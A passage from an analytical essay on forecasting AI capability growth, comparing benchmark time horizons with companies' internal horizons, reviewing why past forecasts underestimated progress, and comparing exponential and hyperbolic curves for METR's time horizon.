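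Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a program can score them, while real research is messier.

Part of that largest gap probably comes from converting benchmark scores into hours. METR's 80% horizon had reached 3 hours by April, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 7 hours by September rather than 27, though 7 hours is still about 35 times as long as 12 minutes.

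Naam also responds to three objections: that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong score to convert, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Outsiders can't check the second objection, since Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. With METR's logistic curve and the steepness used earlier (b = 0.7), the horizon halves if 10% of tasks are impossible and falls to a nineteenth if 19% are. At 20% there is no 80% horizon, because the AI's success rate stays below 80% at every task length.

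The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks, and would shrink by less than 40% if 19% of tasks were impossible. Comparing benchmarks with real work at 50% success would therefore show whether impossible tasks explain most of the gap.

A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, without changing the shape of the trend. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That would undermine the forecasts' growth rate as well as their starting point, but four months is a very short period for estimating a trend.

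### Most forecasters were too slow

Forecasts of benchmark scores, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected less. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

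Todd's forecasts from August 2025 were among the more optimistic, but they were still far too low on two tests. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. The median AI researcher surveyed in late 2024 expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

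Todd gives two main reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read test scores on the wrong scale. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

The record favours forecasters who expected some acceleration, though not the most extreme forecasts. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027. But this record covers only one 18-month period, in which growth happened to speed up, and its many benchmarks are not independent tests. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would have little visible effect on employment or economic output by now.

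Forecasters often predict a slowdown too early. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of official solar power forecasts, which repeatedly predicted that yearly installations would level off, though installations kept growing. The essay recommends using Lindy's law when nobody understands what drives a trend. Under this rule, a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has, and one that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a*+*t*) chance of lasting another *t* years. Counting from 2019, AI progress has lasted seven years, so the rule gives a 22% chance that it ends within the next two.

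The answer depends on what counts as the trend. The essay applies the rule to AI progress in general, but a forecaster extending a growth rate needs that rate to last. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up in late 2024, about two years ago. By the same rule, there is an even chance that the growth rate will change again within two years, and the rule doesn't indicate whether it will rise or fall.

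### Comparing curves a few doublings ahead

Past data rarely identify a single curve, so a forecaster can fit several and see how long they agree. The table compares several curves for METR's time horizon, starting from about 40 hours in November 2026. The slow curve returns to the seven-month doubling time of earlier years. The others start with the current doubling time of 3.6 months. In the last two, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by 10% in one curve and 20% in the other.

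| Curve | After 3.6 months | After 7.2 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow exponential | 57 hours | 82 hours | 240 hours |
| Current exponential | 80 hours | 160 hours | 1,280 hours |
| Hyperbola, d = 0.9 | 80 hours | 174 hours | 3,800 hours |
| Hyperbola, d = 0.8 | 80 hours | 196 hours | infinite |

Two doublings ahead, in mid-2027, the current exponential and the two hyperbolas differ by at most 23%, which is less than the error in METR's measurements. Together they forecast 160 to 200 hours, but all three assume that growth won't slow down. Allowing for a slowdown widens the range to about 80 to 200 hours. By May 2028 the range runs from 240 hours to infinity, and a single figure would hide how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve.

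The forecaster should also say in advance which observation would decide between the curves. A horizon near 80 hours in mid-2027 would count strongly against all three faster curves. Telling the exponential from the hyperbolas takes longer. The fifth doubling, from 640 to 1,280 hours, takes 3.6 months on the exponential, 2.4 on one hyperbola and 1.5 on the other. To measure that doubling, METR would need tasks that take a person about eight months, and would need to use the same tasks throughout so that a change in the test would not be mistaken for a change in the trend.
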